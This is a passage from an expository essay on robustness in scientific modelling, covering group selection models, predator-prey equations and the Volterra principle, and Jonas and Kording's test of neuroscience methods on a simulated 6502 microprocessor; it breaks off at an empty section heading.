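The size of the response made Wade go back to the models, and he published *A Critical Review of the Models of Group Selection* in 1978. By Wimsatt's account, the twelve models Wade reviewed differed in most of their simplifying assumptions, but each made at least three of the same five, and five models made all of them. All five assumptions were biologically unrealistic, and each one separately made group selection look weaker.

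Those counts imply a lot of overlap. Any two models that each make at least three of the five assumptions must share at least one. Five models make all five assumptions and the other seven make at least three each, for a total of at least 46 uses, so at least one assumption must appear in ten or more of the twelve models.

Wimsatt explains what is wrong with four of the assumptions and refers readers to Wade for the other. One assumption is that the trait depends on a single gene with alternative forms. This was not true in Wade's beetle experiments, where both individual and group selection acted on traits influenced by many genes. The assumption matters because genes can work differently in combination, and a group can keep together a combination that no single gene carries.

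Goodnight, a former student of Wade's, found an extreme case of this. In experiments published in 1990, he kept two species of flour beetle together and selected whole communities for the population size or emigration rate of one species. The communities responded to selection, but when he separated the species, the differences between the selected lines vanished. When he paired a selected species with an unselected strain of the other, the response returned for emigration rate but not for population size. The response in population size therefore depended on the genes of both species at once. Goodnight argues that only selection above the level of the individual can act on such an interaction between species.

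The modellers also assumed that groups differ in how long they survive but not in how fast they reproduce. Evolutionary biologists have known since Darwin that differences in reproduction usually have the larger effect. In the invented example, group 1 produces 244 offspring and group 2 produces 136. If both sent out the same number of migrants, the covariance would be zero and altruists could only decline.

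Wade's 1985 paper shows how a modeller can exclude group selection without noticing. In "soft selection" models, each site sends out a fixed share of the migrants however well its inhabitants have done. Maynard Smith, one of the main critics of group selection, used such a model in 1962 to study how different habitats preserve genetic variety. He set the groups' contributions to a constant so that he could solve the equations, and this assumption excluded group selection from the start.

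Many modellers also assumed that group selection and individual selection pull in opposite directions. This is true of altruism by definition, but it is a poor assumption about traits in general. Animal breeders often select the best families and the best animals within them at the same time, and Wade notes that combining the two kinds of selection can work significantly better than either alone. A biologist who looks only at cases of conflict will count group selection as important only when it overrides individual selection.

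### The migrant pool

The remaining assumption is about how new groups begin. In a migrant pool, animals leaving all the existing groups mix together, and each new group's founders are a random sample of the mixture. Slatkin (1977), in *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species Subject to Frequent Local Extinctions*, compared this with a propagule pool, in which all the founders of a new group come from the same parent group. Real species can fall anywhere between the two. Most earlier analyses of group selection had used the migrant pool, whereas Wade's beetles came from a propagule pool.

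Slatkin's formulas show what mixing does to the differences between groups. Let x be the frequency of a gene across all groups, σ² the variance of that frequency between groups, and k the number of founders of each new group. Diploid animals carry two copies of each gene, so k founders bring 2k copies. The variance between the new groups is then:

- with a migrant pool, x(1 − x)/2k
- with a propagule pool, (1 − 1/2k)σ² + x(1 − x)/2k

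If a gene's frequency is 0.28 in half the groups and 0.72 in the other half, its mean frequency is 0.5 and the variance between groups is about 0.05. When each new group has five founders, drawing them from a mixed migrant pool halves the variance to 0.25/10, or 0.025. Drawing them from a single parent group, as in the propagule pool, increases it to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.025, or 0.07.

The source of the variance matters even more than its size. When each new group is founded from one parent group, 0.05 of the 0.07 is inherited from the parents and 0.02 comes from chance in drawing ten gene copies. With a migrant pool, all of the 0.025 comes from chance. A group with many altruists may send out more migrants, but the groups they help to found are no more altruistic than any others. If founding from one parent continues without further mixing, the variance rises to 0.088 in the next round and 0.104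 in the one after, whereas it stays at 0.025 if everybody mixes each time.

The migrant pool looks harmless to someone thinking about individuals. Population geneticists routinely assume that animals within a population mate at random, and the migrant pool applies the same simplification to migration. The mixing doesn't change how many offspring any animal has. It also leaves the overall gene frequency at 0.5, so a modeller who tracks only that number sees no loss.

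At the group level, the same assumption is about heredity, because it determines how much a new group resembles the one its founders came from. Wimsatt compares it to an extreme form of blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are an average of their parents. R. A. Fisher showed in 1930 that blending would make evolution practically impossible. If every child's height were the average of its parents' heights, and couples formed at random, the variance in height would halve in each generation, and selection would soon have no variation to act on. In the migrant pool, all the existing groups are parents of each new group. The models of group selection therefore contained an assumption that biologists would have rejected in a model of individual selection, where it would make each child an average of the whole town. Modellers could have recognised this by asking what it means, at the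 group level, to have offspring.

The comparison between 0.07 and 0.025 holds for one round of founding, but the long-run result can differ. Slatkin's formulas come from a model in which migrants arrive from an outside source with a fixed gene frequency. In another of his models, all migrants came from the other groups and new mutations kept appearing. There, extinction and recolonisation always made the groups more alike, because when one group's descendants take over another's site, the two sites share recent ancestors. Founding each new group from a single parent group had a stronger effect than founding it from a mixture of groups. Slatkin and Wade (1978), in *Group selection on a quantitative character*, compared the two ways of founding groups again, but included selection and used a trait that varies by degrees rather than depending on one gene.

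### When agreement counts as evidence

In 1981, Wimsatt used the group selection models as his main example of how agreement can mislead. His paper is about robustness, a term he took from Levins. A result is robust if several independent methods lead to it. The methods may be different senses, instruments, experiments or models, or theories at different levels of organisation. The researcher looks for what stays the same across them, finds out how far the agreement extends, and explains any disagreements.

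Wimsatt supports this with two formulas from the engineering theory of reliability. The first applies to a chain of reasoning with m steps, each of which goes wrong with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole chain is sound with probability (1 − p)^m, so ten steps that are each 98 per cent reliable make an argument that is only 82 per cent reliable. A chain of reasoning is therefore usually less reliable than its least reliable step. The second formula applies to m separate derivations of the same result, each of which fails with probability p. If they fail independently, they all fail with probability p^m. Three such ten-step arguments would all fail only about six times in a thousand.

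He concludes that scientists should be wary of theories that derive everything from a few axioms. Removing redundant assumptions makes a theory more elegant, but it makes the derivations longer and leaves fewer of them. Redundancy also limits the damage when someone finds a contradiction, which then casts doubt on results that depend on the contradictory assumptions but not on those with other support.

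The formula p^m gives the chance that every derivation fails. This is not quite the chance that an agreed conclusion is false, which also depends on how plausible the conclusion was beforehand and how often faulty derivations give the same wrong answer. Still, if twelve models each had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, all twelve would be wrong about four times in a billion.

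Now suppose the models share an assumption that has a probability of 0.2 of being wrong, and that every model fails if it is. If the assumption is right, each model can still fail for reasons of its own, also with probability 0.2. The chance that all m models fail is then:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2^m

| Number of models | All fail, errors independent | All fail, one assumption shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
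| 2 | 0.04 | 0.232 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.206 |
| 12 | 0.000000004 | 0.200 |

The last column never falls below 0.2, because adding models reduces only the second term. After the third model, further agreement adds almost no support. Someone who counted the models without comparing their assumptions would think the conclusion practically certain, even though it still had a one-in-five chance of resting on a mistake. This is pseudo-robustness, and the traffic models' agreement about the morning peak is an example. That case was worse than the one in the table, because the shared assumptions were false rather than just doubtful, and they were all wrong in the same direction.

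Wimsatt asks why so many modellers made them. Some of these biologists were sympathetic to group selection and others were sceptical, so prejudice against the idea cannot be the whole explanation. He blames nine reductionist strategies for research and modelling, which he had listed in a 1980 paper on the units of selection controversy, together with a habit of seeing groups as mere collections of individuals. One effect he describes is the bias towards simplifying a system's environment first. Another entry, summarised in *Reductionist research strategies and their biases*, is describing a relational property as if it belonged to one thing alone. In the invented example, an altruist has 2.4 offspring in group 1 and 1.2 in group 2, so a model that gave altruism one fixed fitness would make this error.

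Wimsatt calls the coincidence "radically improbable", which is too strong. It would be improbable if twelve people had chosen their assumptions independently, but modellers usually start from an earlier model and change part of it. A single gene and a well-mixed pool also make the equations much easier to solve. This explanation fits reasonably well with Wimsatt's, since he sees heuristics as ways of saving effort, but it doesn't require modellers to see groups in any special way.

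Pseudo-robustness removes the support that the models seemed to give each other, but it doesn't show that their conclusion was false. The same test applies to the evidence for group selection. Goodnight lists twelve laboratory studies or pairs of studies, all of which found a significant response. Eight of them used flour beetles, whose numbers depend on egg-eating, but the rest include studies of thale cress, chickens and microbial communities, so the agreement isn't limited to beetles. In most of the twelve, however, the experimenter chose which groups would reproduce, and more experiments of this kind would not establish how often group selection happens in nature.

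### The reply from kin selection

Kin selection explains altruism as help between relatives, who tend to carry the same genes. W. D. Hamilton set out the theory in 1964. In its simplest form, an altruistic trait spreads if rb > c, where c is what the altruist loses, b is what others gain, and r is how closely the altruist is related to them. Many biologists preferred kin selection to group selection because it applies whether or not animals live in distinct groups and identifies which animals should help which.

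Supporters of kin selection have a good reply to Wade. A beetle population whose founders all come from one parent population is full of relatives. Hamilton's rule predicts that restraint can spread there, so they can describe the experiment as a demonstration of kin selection. Wade's 1985 paper supports this mathematically, showing that the two-part formula for group selection also covers kin selection, with families as the groups. Goodnight adds that Hamilton's r is, more generally, the share of the total variance that lies between groups.

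In the example with five founders, if mating within groups is random, the variance between individuals in the same group is half the average of x(1 − x), which is 0.1125 for the migrant pool and 0.09 for the propagule pool. The share of variance between groups is then 0.025/0.1375, or 0.18, for the migrant pool and 0.07/0.16, or 0.44, for the propagule pool. By Hamilton's rule, an altruist who gives up one offspring has to provide others with more than 5.5 if founders mix, but only about 2.3 if they come from the same group.

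The kin-selection account therefore explains Wade's result well, but it does not make the models he criticised correct. Assuming a migrant pool is the same as assuming low relatedness, so a modeller who did so would underestimate altruism whether they described it in terms of kin selection or group selection. Kin-selection theorists and the sceptical models were both right, though, that altruists do badly in groups of unrelated animals that form at random.

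Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, measured how much the composition of groups matters. They bred quail for their weight at 43 days and kept them sixteen to a cage. Quail attack and sometimes eat their cage-mates, so a bird's weight depends partly on its neighbours' genes. The researchers recorded a weight of zero for any bird that died before weighing. In one line the cage-mates were half-siblings or closer relatives, and in the other they came from different families. Over seventeen rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams a round in the kin groups and 0.13 grams in the mixed groups. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the kin groups and 8.5 per cent in the mixed groups.

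Both kin-selection and group-selection theorists can claim this result. Relatedness made the response ten times larger, as a kin-selection theorist would expect. This happened because breeders were chosen using their relatives' performance, so when relatives shared a cage, the cage's performance counted too. The responses did not differ significantly from the predictions of existing theory, which makes it harder to claim that either side needs new mathematics.

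Goodnight still objects to treating kin selection as the more basic idea. He argues that it combines selection against altruists within groups, selection for groups that contain them, and inheritance of the trait, and that experimenters can learn more by measuring the three separately. Processes other than kinship can also increase the differences between groups. If altruism is more heritable between groups than between individuals, it can spread even when selection against it within groups is stronger than selection for it between groups.

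### What still divides biologists

Part of the dispute is about what to call group selection. Suppose strong animals have three offspring and weak ones have one, whatever group they live in. If two groups have 100 members each, the one with 80 strong members has 260 offspring and the one with 20 strong members has 140. By Price's method, this is group selection because the group with more strong animals produces more offspring. Goodnight uses contextual analysis, which tests whether individuals with the same trait do better in one group than in another. Here they do not, so by this method there is no group selection.

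The methods' results are reversed if each site can send out only 200 young. Group output is now equal, so Price's method detects no group selection. Contextual analysis does detect it, because a strong animal has about 2.3 surviving offspring in the first group and 4.3 in the second, where its rivals are weaker. Biologists can agree on every birth and death in both cases and still disagree about which case is group selection. Mayo and Gilinsky (1987) similarly distinguish two kinds of model. In one, group properties affect individuals' fitness, but this is not a separate causal process. In the other, if the model is properly framed, selection acts on groups in a way that does not reduce to selection on individuals.

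Dimond describes the controversy as several linked debates, in which people can read the same experimental data differently. That helps explain why the beetle experiments changed so few minds. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14*, which defends group selection, complains that they didn't change more. Wilson and Wilson, in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, blame a reluctance to revisit the decisions of the 1960s. Why Evolution Is True's *The demise of group selection* (2012) argues instead that the evidence from nature favours selection on individuals and kin, and complains that advocates of group selection make their case in books for the general public. Muir and colleagues reported in 2013 that most biologists considered classical group selection, in which whole groups reproduce or die out, an improbable explanation of cooperation.

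The sceptics' point about nature is the hardest to answer with more models or laboratory work. Yet theorists keep finding that earlier pessimism depended on restrictive assumptions. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) notes that most of the literature had studied interactions between pairs, or public goods whose benefit rises linearly with the number of contributors. In these models, even modest migration appeared to be a serious obstacle to altruism. With more complex group interactions, altruists who help only under certain conditions could spread even when initially rare, at realistic group sizes and migration levels.

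How animals or microbes disperse also remains an open question. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance of whole-group trait altruism in microbial populations* (2023) simulates altruistic and selfish cells. In a single population, altruists could arise when nutrients were very scarce, but they were unlikely to persist once selfish mutants appeared. The study then compares two ways cells could spread between many separate populations: pooling all the cells and redistributing them, as in the models theorists cite most, or moving a sample from one donor group into another.

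## Predators and prey: population equations against simulated individuals

Ecologists model predators and their prey at two levels. Population equations describe only the number of animals of each species, whereas individual-based models simulate births, deaths and kills one at a time. Both kinds of model imply that a poison that kills predators and prey alike will increase the proportion of prey. They disagree about whether the two populations keep rising and falling in cycles. Philosophers have used the result about poison to argue over how much support a result gains when several models, all partly false, imply it. This question also matters for the group selection models.

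### Why a poison favours the prey

In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed a pair of equations for a prey species with V animals and a predator species with P:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Without predators, the prey multiply at rate r. Each predator catches a fraction a of the prey per unit of time and turns each catch into b new predators. Predators die at rate m. Suppose r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.5. When there are 100 prey, each predator catches one per unit of time, and it needs two catches to produce one new predator.

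The number of prey holds steady when r = aP, so P = r/a. The number of predators holds steady when abV = m, so V = m/(ab). At equilibrium there are 100 of each here. The equilibrium number of prey therefore depends on how fast the predators die, and the number of predators on how fast the prey grow. A poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2 lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, which moves the equilibrium to 140 prey and 80 predators. Predators that die sooner need denser prey to replace themselves, and prey that grow more slowly can feed fewer predators.

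From any other starting point, the two populations circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it. Volterra showed that their averages over a full cycle equal the equilibrium values. Dividing the second equation by P gives the predators' growth rate per head, abV − m. After a full cycle there are as many predators as at the start, so this rate must have averaged zero and V must have averaged m/(ab). The same argument with the first equation gives an average of r/a predators.

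*The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) recounts that predators in the Adriatic became more common relative to their prey when fishing declined during the First World War, and that the ratio shifted back when fishing recovered. Volterra was trying to explain these shifts. Fishing acts like the poison because nets catch both predators and prey. But Pearson disputed the fishery statistics in 1927, so the shifts may not have happened.

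### Which models keep the principle

Few population biologists now consider the Lotka-Volterra equations realistic. In the equations, prey without predators multiply without limit, and predators never eat their fill. Small additions can also make the endless cycles die out or grow, so any result derived from the equations might be an artefact. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, therefore tested the Volterra principle in three ways. They varied the values of r, m, a and b (parameter robustness), changed the mechanisms in the equations (structural robustness), and replaced the equations with simulated individuals (representational robustness). They concluded that the principle survives all three tests.

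The altered equations included competition among the prey and predators that can eat only so much. Simple versions of both changes show what happens to the example. With competition, each additional prey animal lowers the prey's growth rate by 1/500. With limited appetite, each catch takes up half a unit of time in which the predator cannot hunt. The same poison then has these effects:

| Model | Prey at equilibrium | Predators at equilibrium | Predators per prey | Near the equilibrium |
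|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 → 140 | 100 → 80 | 1.00 → 0.57 | cycles of constant size |
| Competing prey | 100 → 140 | 80 → 52 | 0.80 → 0.37 | cycles die out |
| Limited appetite | 200 → 467 | 200 → 267 | 1.00 → 0.57 | cycles grow |

Predators become scarcer relative to prey in all three models. In the last one, however, the number of predators rises, which contradicts Weisberg and Reisman's version of the principle, in which prey increase and predators decrease. That model's equilibrium has little practical meaning, because the population moves ever further away from it. Weisberg's model with limited appetite ends in a limit cycle, a cycle of fixed size to which the population returns after a disturbance. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* points out that the average over such a cycle need not equal the equilibrium, so one would have to prove that the principle also applies to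 the average.

A short argument covers all these models at once. Each predator has to eat m/b prey per unit of time to replace itself, and the prey population can lose only as many animals as it adds by growth. If g is the prey's growth rate per head, the ratio at equilibrium is therefore

P/V = bg/m

The poison lowers g and raises m, and both changes reduce the ratio. It also increases the number of prey, and if the prey compete, this slows their growth per head, which lowers g and the ratio further. The 2017 paper proves the result for a general family of equations named after the ecologist G. F. Gause, in which crowding never speeds up prey growth and predators catch more when prey are denser. Both of Weisberg's altered models belong to this family, so their agreement is a case of pseudo-robustness.

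The proof also shows where the principle could fail. Prey might grow faster per head as they become more numerous, for instance if animals in a sparse population rarely find mates. Or predators might catch less when prey are dense, because the prey are toxic or get in each other's way. The paper concludes that faster growth can break the principle even at a stable equilibrium, one to which the population returns after a small disturbance. That seems wrong for small doses. Let c be the number of prey that one predator catches per unit of time, and let g′ and c′ be the rates at which g and c change with V. If predators catch more when prey are denser, the condition for stability is

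g′/g − c′/c < −1/V

At equilibrium, P/V = g/c. A small dose raises V, and the inequality ensures that g/c then falls fast enough for P to fall too. The principle, in Weisberg and Reisman's stronger wording, therefore holds for small doses at every stable equilibrium in the family. It could fail only if the dose were large enough to move the population across a range where the equilibrium is unstable.

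Volterra extended his principle to many species, but he had to exclude any species that is both predator and prey. Suppose a beetle eats aphids and birds eat the beetle. An insecticide that kills all three raises the beetle's death rate but also kills birds that eat it, so we can't use the two-species result to predict whether beetles will become more common.

For the third kind of test, Weisberg and Reisman built two individual-based models, in which chance partly determined what happened to each animal, and recovered the principle. One was a version of a wolf-and-sheep simulation written in NetLogo, a programming environment for such models. In the usually stable variant of that simulation, sheep starve unless they find grass, which takes a fixed time to regrow after being eaten. According to the simulation's documentation, the classic equations underestimate extinctions in small populations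 because they allow fractions of an animal. A population of 0.3 wolves can recover in the equations, but the simulation allows only whole wolves. The principle therefore describes averages while both species survive, and a poison could easily kill the last few wolves.

### Cycles that the equations miss

In *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity* (2005), the physicists McKane and Newman found a case where the two levels conflict. Their model has N sites, each holding a predator, a prey animal or nothing. The computer repeatedly draws sites at random. If it draws a prey animal and an empty site, the prey may fill the site with offspring. If it draws a predator and a prey animal, the predator may eat the prey, and the prey's site is then either left empty or filled by a new predator. Animals may also die of other causes. Any two sites can be drawn together,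 so the model has no geography. The prey compete for space because they can breed only into empty sites.

McKane and Newman derived population equations from these rules by letting N become infinite. With their rates and 3,200 sites, the equations settle at 320 prey and about 1,309 predators. The equations and the simulated individuals agree on averages, including how a poison changes them. For example, a poison that adds 0.02 to the death rate of each species moves the averages to 384 prey and about 1,251 predators.

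The population equations and the simulations of individuals differ on whether cycles last. In the equations, any disturbance dies out, with each swing about a third as large as the one before. A single simulated population keeps swinging for as long as the simulation runs. When McKane and Newman averaged 500 simulations, the result was almost indistinguishable from the equations, because the simulations peak at different times and the peaks of some cancel the troughs of others. The equations describe the average correctly, but anyone who treats that average as a typical population will wrongly expect the population to settle.

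To see why the swings last, let x and y be the departures of predators and prey from their equilibrium densities, multiplied by √N. When N is large, they approximately follow

dx/dt = 0.41y + random births and deaths

dy/dt = −0.22x − 0.1y + random births and deaths

Extra prey feed more predators (0.41), and extra predators eat more prey (−0.22). Extra prey also leave fewer empty sites to breed into (−0.1).

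Suppose more prey than usual happen to be born. The predators eat better and multiply, which reduces the prey population below its average. Many predators then starve, and the prey recover. Without further chance events, this cycle would repeat about every 21 units of time, roughly two predator lifetimes, with competition among the prey making each swing smaller than the last.

But chance events continue, and because they follow no rhythm, they push the populations at every frequency equally. Pushes that alternate quickly in direction cancel before the numbers have moved far, and the populations adjust to very slow pushes as they happen. Pushes that happen to repeat about every 21 units arrive in time with the swings and enlarge them. Larger swings also lose more to competition, so they grow only until the losses match what chance adds.

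McKane and Newman calculated how strongly the predators fluctuate at each frequency ω:

S(ω) = (α + βω²) / [(ω² − Ω²)² + Γ²ω²]

Here the natural frequency Ω is √(0.41 × 0.22) = 0.3, and the damping Γ is 0.1. The constants α and β, which measure the random births and deaths, are about 0.014 and 0.082 at these rates. When ω is close to 0.3, the first bracket in the denominator is almost zero and only the damping limits the fluctuations. S rises from 1.7 at zero frequency, which corresponds to the ordinary size of random fluctuations, to about 24 near 0.29. S measures squared size, so this 14-fold rise means the fluctuations themselves are less than four times as large. McKane and Newman call the amplification "very large", which seems a little overstated for these settings.

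The resonance needs no outside disturbance, and nobody has to tune the rhythm of the pushes. M. S. Bartlett wrote down similar equations nearly fifty years earlier, but he missed the resonance and so expected only small cycles.

The factor of 14 does not depend on the size of the population, but the visible effect does. Random departures grow in proportion to √N, while the population grows in proportion to N. The same equations give these values for the prey, with the standard deviation as the typical departure:

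| Sites | Average number of prey | Typical departure | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 3,200 | 320 | 48 | 15% |
| 320,000 | 32,000 | 477 | 1.5% |

The first row is a rough estimate, because the approximation requires a large N, but it suggests that the prey could easily die out. The cycles disappear completely only in an infinite population, as McKane and Newman say, but an ecologist counting animals in the field would hardly notice a swing of 1.5 per cent. Weaker damping would make the swings larger at every population size, and McKane and Newman warn that it could put even large populations at risk of extinction.

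Theorists had usually obtained lasting cycles by adding a mechanism, such as predators' limited appetite, to the equations. McKane and Newman showed that such a mechanism may not be necessary, though their result does not establish which mechanism operates in nature. *Beyond Diagonal Noise* (2026) surveys later work that found noise-sustained cycles in models that include space, more species or other forms of predation.

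*Efficient ensemble stochastic algorithms for agent-based models with spatial predator-prey dynamics* (2021) suggests that the theory might explain experiments with rotifers, tiny freshwater animals, and the algae they eat. Both populations oscillated for up to about 50 cycles, or 300 rotifer generations. This persistence isn't enough to confirm the theory, because a limit cycle would persist too. Comparing cultures of different sizes would be a better test. If random births and deaths sustain the cycles, a well-mixed culture with four times the volume and the same density should have swings half as large relative to its average population. If the populations follow a limit cycle, the relative size of the swings should stay about the same.

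McKane and Newman's model of individuals also makes simplifications. All animals of a species are identical, so a newborn predator hunts as well as an adult, and every animal can meet every other at any moment. A model in which animals meet only their neighbours could therefore disagree with theirs. But the population equations come from the same rules as the model of individuals, changed only by letting N become infinite and tracking averages, so the mismatch between the two must come from those changes.

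### What agreement among false models proves

Levins (1966) explained in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* why biologists need several simplified models. A faithful model of interacting, evolving species might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Nobody would understand the solution even if the equations could be solved. Biologists therefore have to give up some generality, realism or precision. Fishery biologists often give up generality and measure one stock closely. Physicists who work with Volterra's equations give up realism. Levins preferred to give up precision, for example by assuming only that a curve rises or falls. The general proof of the Volterra principle also gives up precision, because it assumes almost nothing about the growth and predation curves except their direction.

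Such models still contain artificial assumptions, so Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the problem differently. He called similar results from these models a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, the phrase echoes old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers.

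Two models implied that species with a high growth rate have smaller average populations, but Levins called this theorem fragile. In both models, a high growth rate also made an overcrowded population crash faster, an effect nobody had intended. Adding constant predation to the simpler model can reverse the result. If the environment can support 100 animals and predators remove them at a rate of 0.2, a species with a growth rate of 0.5 settles at 60 animals, and one with a growth rate of 1 settles at 80.

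Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among false models is no evidence that their shared result is true. If biologists knew that at least one of their models was correct, any result that followed from all of them would have to be true. But biologists usually know that every one of the models is false in some respect. Including every conceivable model would solve the problem, but nobody can list them all, and models that varied would probably have no result in common.

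In his reply the same year, Levins denied that he had offered agreement as a substitute for observation. He had meant it to show how far a result extends. He also complained that Orzack and Sober treated models as finished, whereas he had described a process in which biologists keep revising them. This is a fair defence of the method, though his remark about truth invites the reading he rejected.

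Weisberg tried to save more of that stronger reading by dividing the claim in two. The first part is conditional: if predators and prey affect each other in a certain way, a poison will favour the prey. Comparing models can establish this part, and it is all that their agreement has to support. The second part is that real animals do affect each other in that way. Supporting it requires evidence that equations of this kind can represent real populations, which Weisberg calls "low-level confirmation".

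In *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen reply that agreement among models cannot make the family more credible than it was before. They illustrate this with equations for competing species that other researchers had applied to technologies. In simulations over a range of growth rates and levels of competition, technologies disappeared at least as fast as new ones arrived when competition was strong. This result matters if competition determines which technologies people adopt, but if people mainly copy their friends, the agreement between simulations shows only that models with the same doubtful assumption behave alike.

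Houkes and Vaesen also doubt that modellers can combine results from equations with results from simulated individuals, because the two may share no mathematical structure that would explain their agreement. McKane and Newman's work partly answers this, since they derived their equations from the rules for individuals. But the derivation also explains why the averages agree, so that agreement is not independent evidence.

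Schupbach proposed in 2016 that agreement between models helps by ruling out rival explanations of a result. When biologists had derived the Volterra principle only from the original equations, a sceptic could attribute it to the assumption that prey multiply without limit. The principle also holds in the model with competing prey, which drops that assumption, so the sceptic needs another explanation. Comparing false models can therefore show which false assumptions do not matter to a result. This answers part of Orzack and Sober's objection, but only for the assumptions somebody has varied. Finding out whether real predators decline after a poisoning still requires observation.

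By Schupbach's test, a new model adds support for a result only if it drops an assumption that might have produced it. In McKane and Newman's equations, the prediction that cycles die out holds for every set of rates at which both species survive, so it has what Weisberg and Reisman call parameter robustness. But trying a thousand combinations of rates would have added no support, because all of them would have assumed an infinite population, and that assumption makes the cycles die out.

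## A microprocessor and a simulated agent: testing methods on systems that are fully known

The geneticists, beetle breeders and ecologists in the earlier cases could compare their models with one another and with observations. But they had no ground truth, meaning an independently known correct account of the system, to check their explanations against. Engineers have one for the machines they design, so a researcher can test a neuroscience method by applying it to a machine and checking whether the result matches how the machine works.

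### A chip treated as a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether biologists could fix a radio with the methods they use on cells. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as electrical switches, are connected. With that wiring diagram, Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip and record or alter any transistor.

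Three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, served as the chip's behaviours. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play them, and it covered only the first ten seconds of each game.

The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in registers, which each store one byte. The adder contains a one-bit adder for each of the eight binary digits. Each one-bit adder is made of logic gates, which are circuits whose output depends in a fixed way on their inputs, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Every game is a list of instructions for this chip, so every game uses the same adder.

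Jonas and Kording treated a transistor switching on as equivalent to a nerve cell firing, then ran the standard neuroscience analyses on the results.

| Method | Result on the chip | How the chip works |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "cell types" | One physical type of transistor, used in different circuits |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples have no direct connection with brightness |
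| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs, strong in the group | Simple, fixed interactions |
| Average activity of a region | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products |
| Granger causality | In Pitfall, the accumulator does not influence the other registers | It does |
| Dimensionality reduction | Some shared patterns follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes data |

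A tuning curve shows how often a cell fires at each value of an external variable, here the brightness of the screen. Jonas and Kording suspect that their curves reflect differences between stages of the game. If the screen is dark while the chip sets up its memory, for instance, any transistor busy during the set-up will appear to be tuned to a dark screen.

Signals can be uncorrelated in pairs and still depend on each other as a group. Suppose two signals are independent, each equally likely to be on or off, and a third is on exactly when one of them is on but not both. No pair of the three is correlated, yet any two determine the third. A one-bit adder computes its sum digit this way when there is no carry-in. Weak correlations between pairs therefore don't justify treating the parts as independent, and when Jonas and Kording assumed independence, the assumption failed badly for larger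 groups.

Granger causality tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another signal beyond what the second signal's own past provides. Some of its results were right, including that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects the results of calculations. When the processor ran Donkey Kong, the test also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

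Dimensionality reduction describes the activity of all the transistors as mixtures of a few shared patterns. Jonas and Kording used six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable result, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. When a pattern matches a signal, neuroscientists often infer that the signal matters to how the brain works. A match with the chip's clock signal would correctly suggest that the chip depends on its clock, but it wouldn't explain how the chip adds numbers.

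Jonas and Kording gave no numerical scores. They compared the methods' results with the layered description that electrical engineering students learn, and judged that none came close. That is a demanding standard for any single method, and neuroscientists usually combine several. But in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the aim as highlighting deficiencies in the "understanding" that such methods give, and a wrong answer about what influences what is a deficiency even by a less demanding standard.

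### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

The experiment closest to a classic brain study was the lesion test. Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what people or animals can no longer do after damage to it. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on permanently and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. They counted 1,565 transistors whose loss made no difference, 1,560 that stopped all three games, 200 that stopped two and 186 that stopped only one. (The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

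Transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that don't belong to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of the 186 transistors are specific to Donkey Kong and others to Space Invaders.

The mistake is the functional localisation fallacy, the assumption that a part's function must be whatever the system can't do without it. Around 1960 the psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that a radio may howl if someone removes a resistor, but the resistor's function isn't to suppress howling, which is just what the other parts do without it. Wimsatt's version also covers inferences from what a system does when someone stimulates a part, so it applies to transistors that are stuck on as well as to missing ones.

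A fault in a part with no connection to any particular game can still stop just one game. Suppose a stuck transistor makes the adder always carry a 1 from the eights column to the sixteens. Adding 9 + 8 still gives 17, because it produces that carry anyway, but 3 + 2 gives 21 instead of 5. If Donkey Kong has to add 3 and 2 before it draws its first picture, and the other games add only 9 and 8, the fault will stop only Donkey Kong.

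The lesion test linked transistors directly to games and skipped the levels in between. Examining the logic gate, one level above the transistor, would have exposed the error, because the gate does the same job in every addition, whichever game is running. The list of instructions, one level below the game, explains why only Donkey Kong fails. Together, the two levels imply that removing the transistor should also break any other program that adds 3 and 2. If the transistor were really specific to Donkey Kong, those programs would still work.

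The number of transistors that look specialised also depends on how many games one tests. With two games instead of three, a transistor would have seemed specific if disabling it stopped one game but not the other. The 186 transistors that each stopped one of the three games, and the 200 that each stopped two, would have passed this test for two of the three possible pairs of games. On average, about 257 transistors would therefore have seemed specific to one game. Adding the third game reduced the number to 186, and a fourth could have removed some of those and added some of the 1,565 that stopped no game. Those 1,565 are not necessarily useless, since some may be needed for instructions that no game used before its first picture.

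### Would better experiments have worked?

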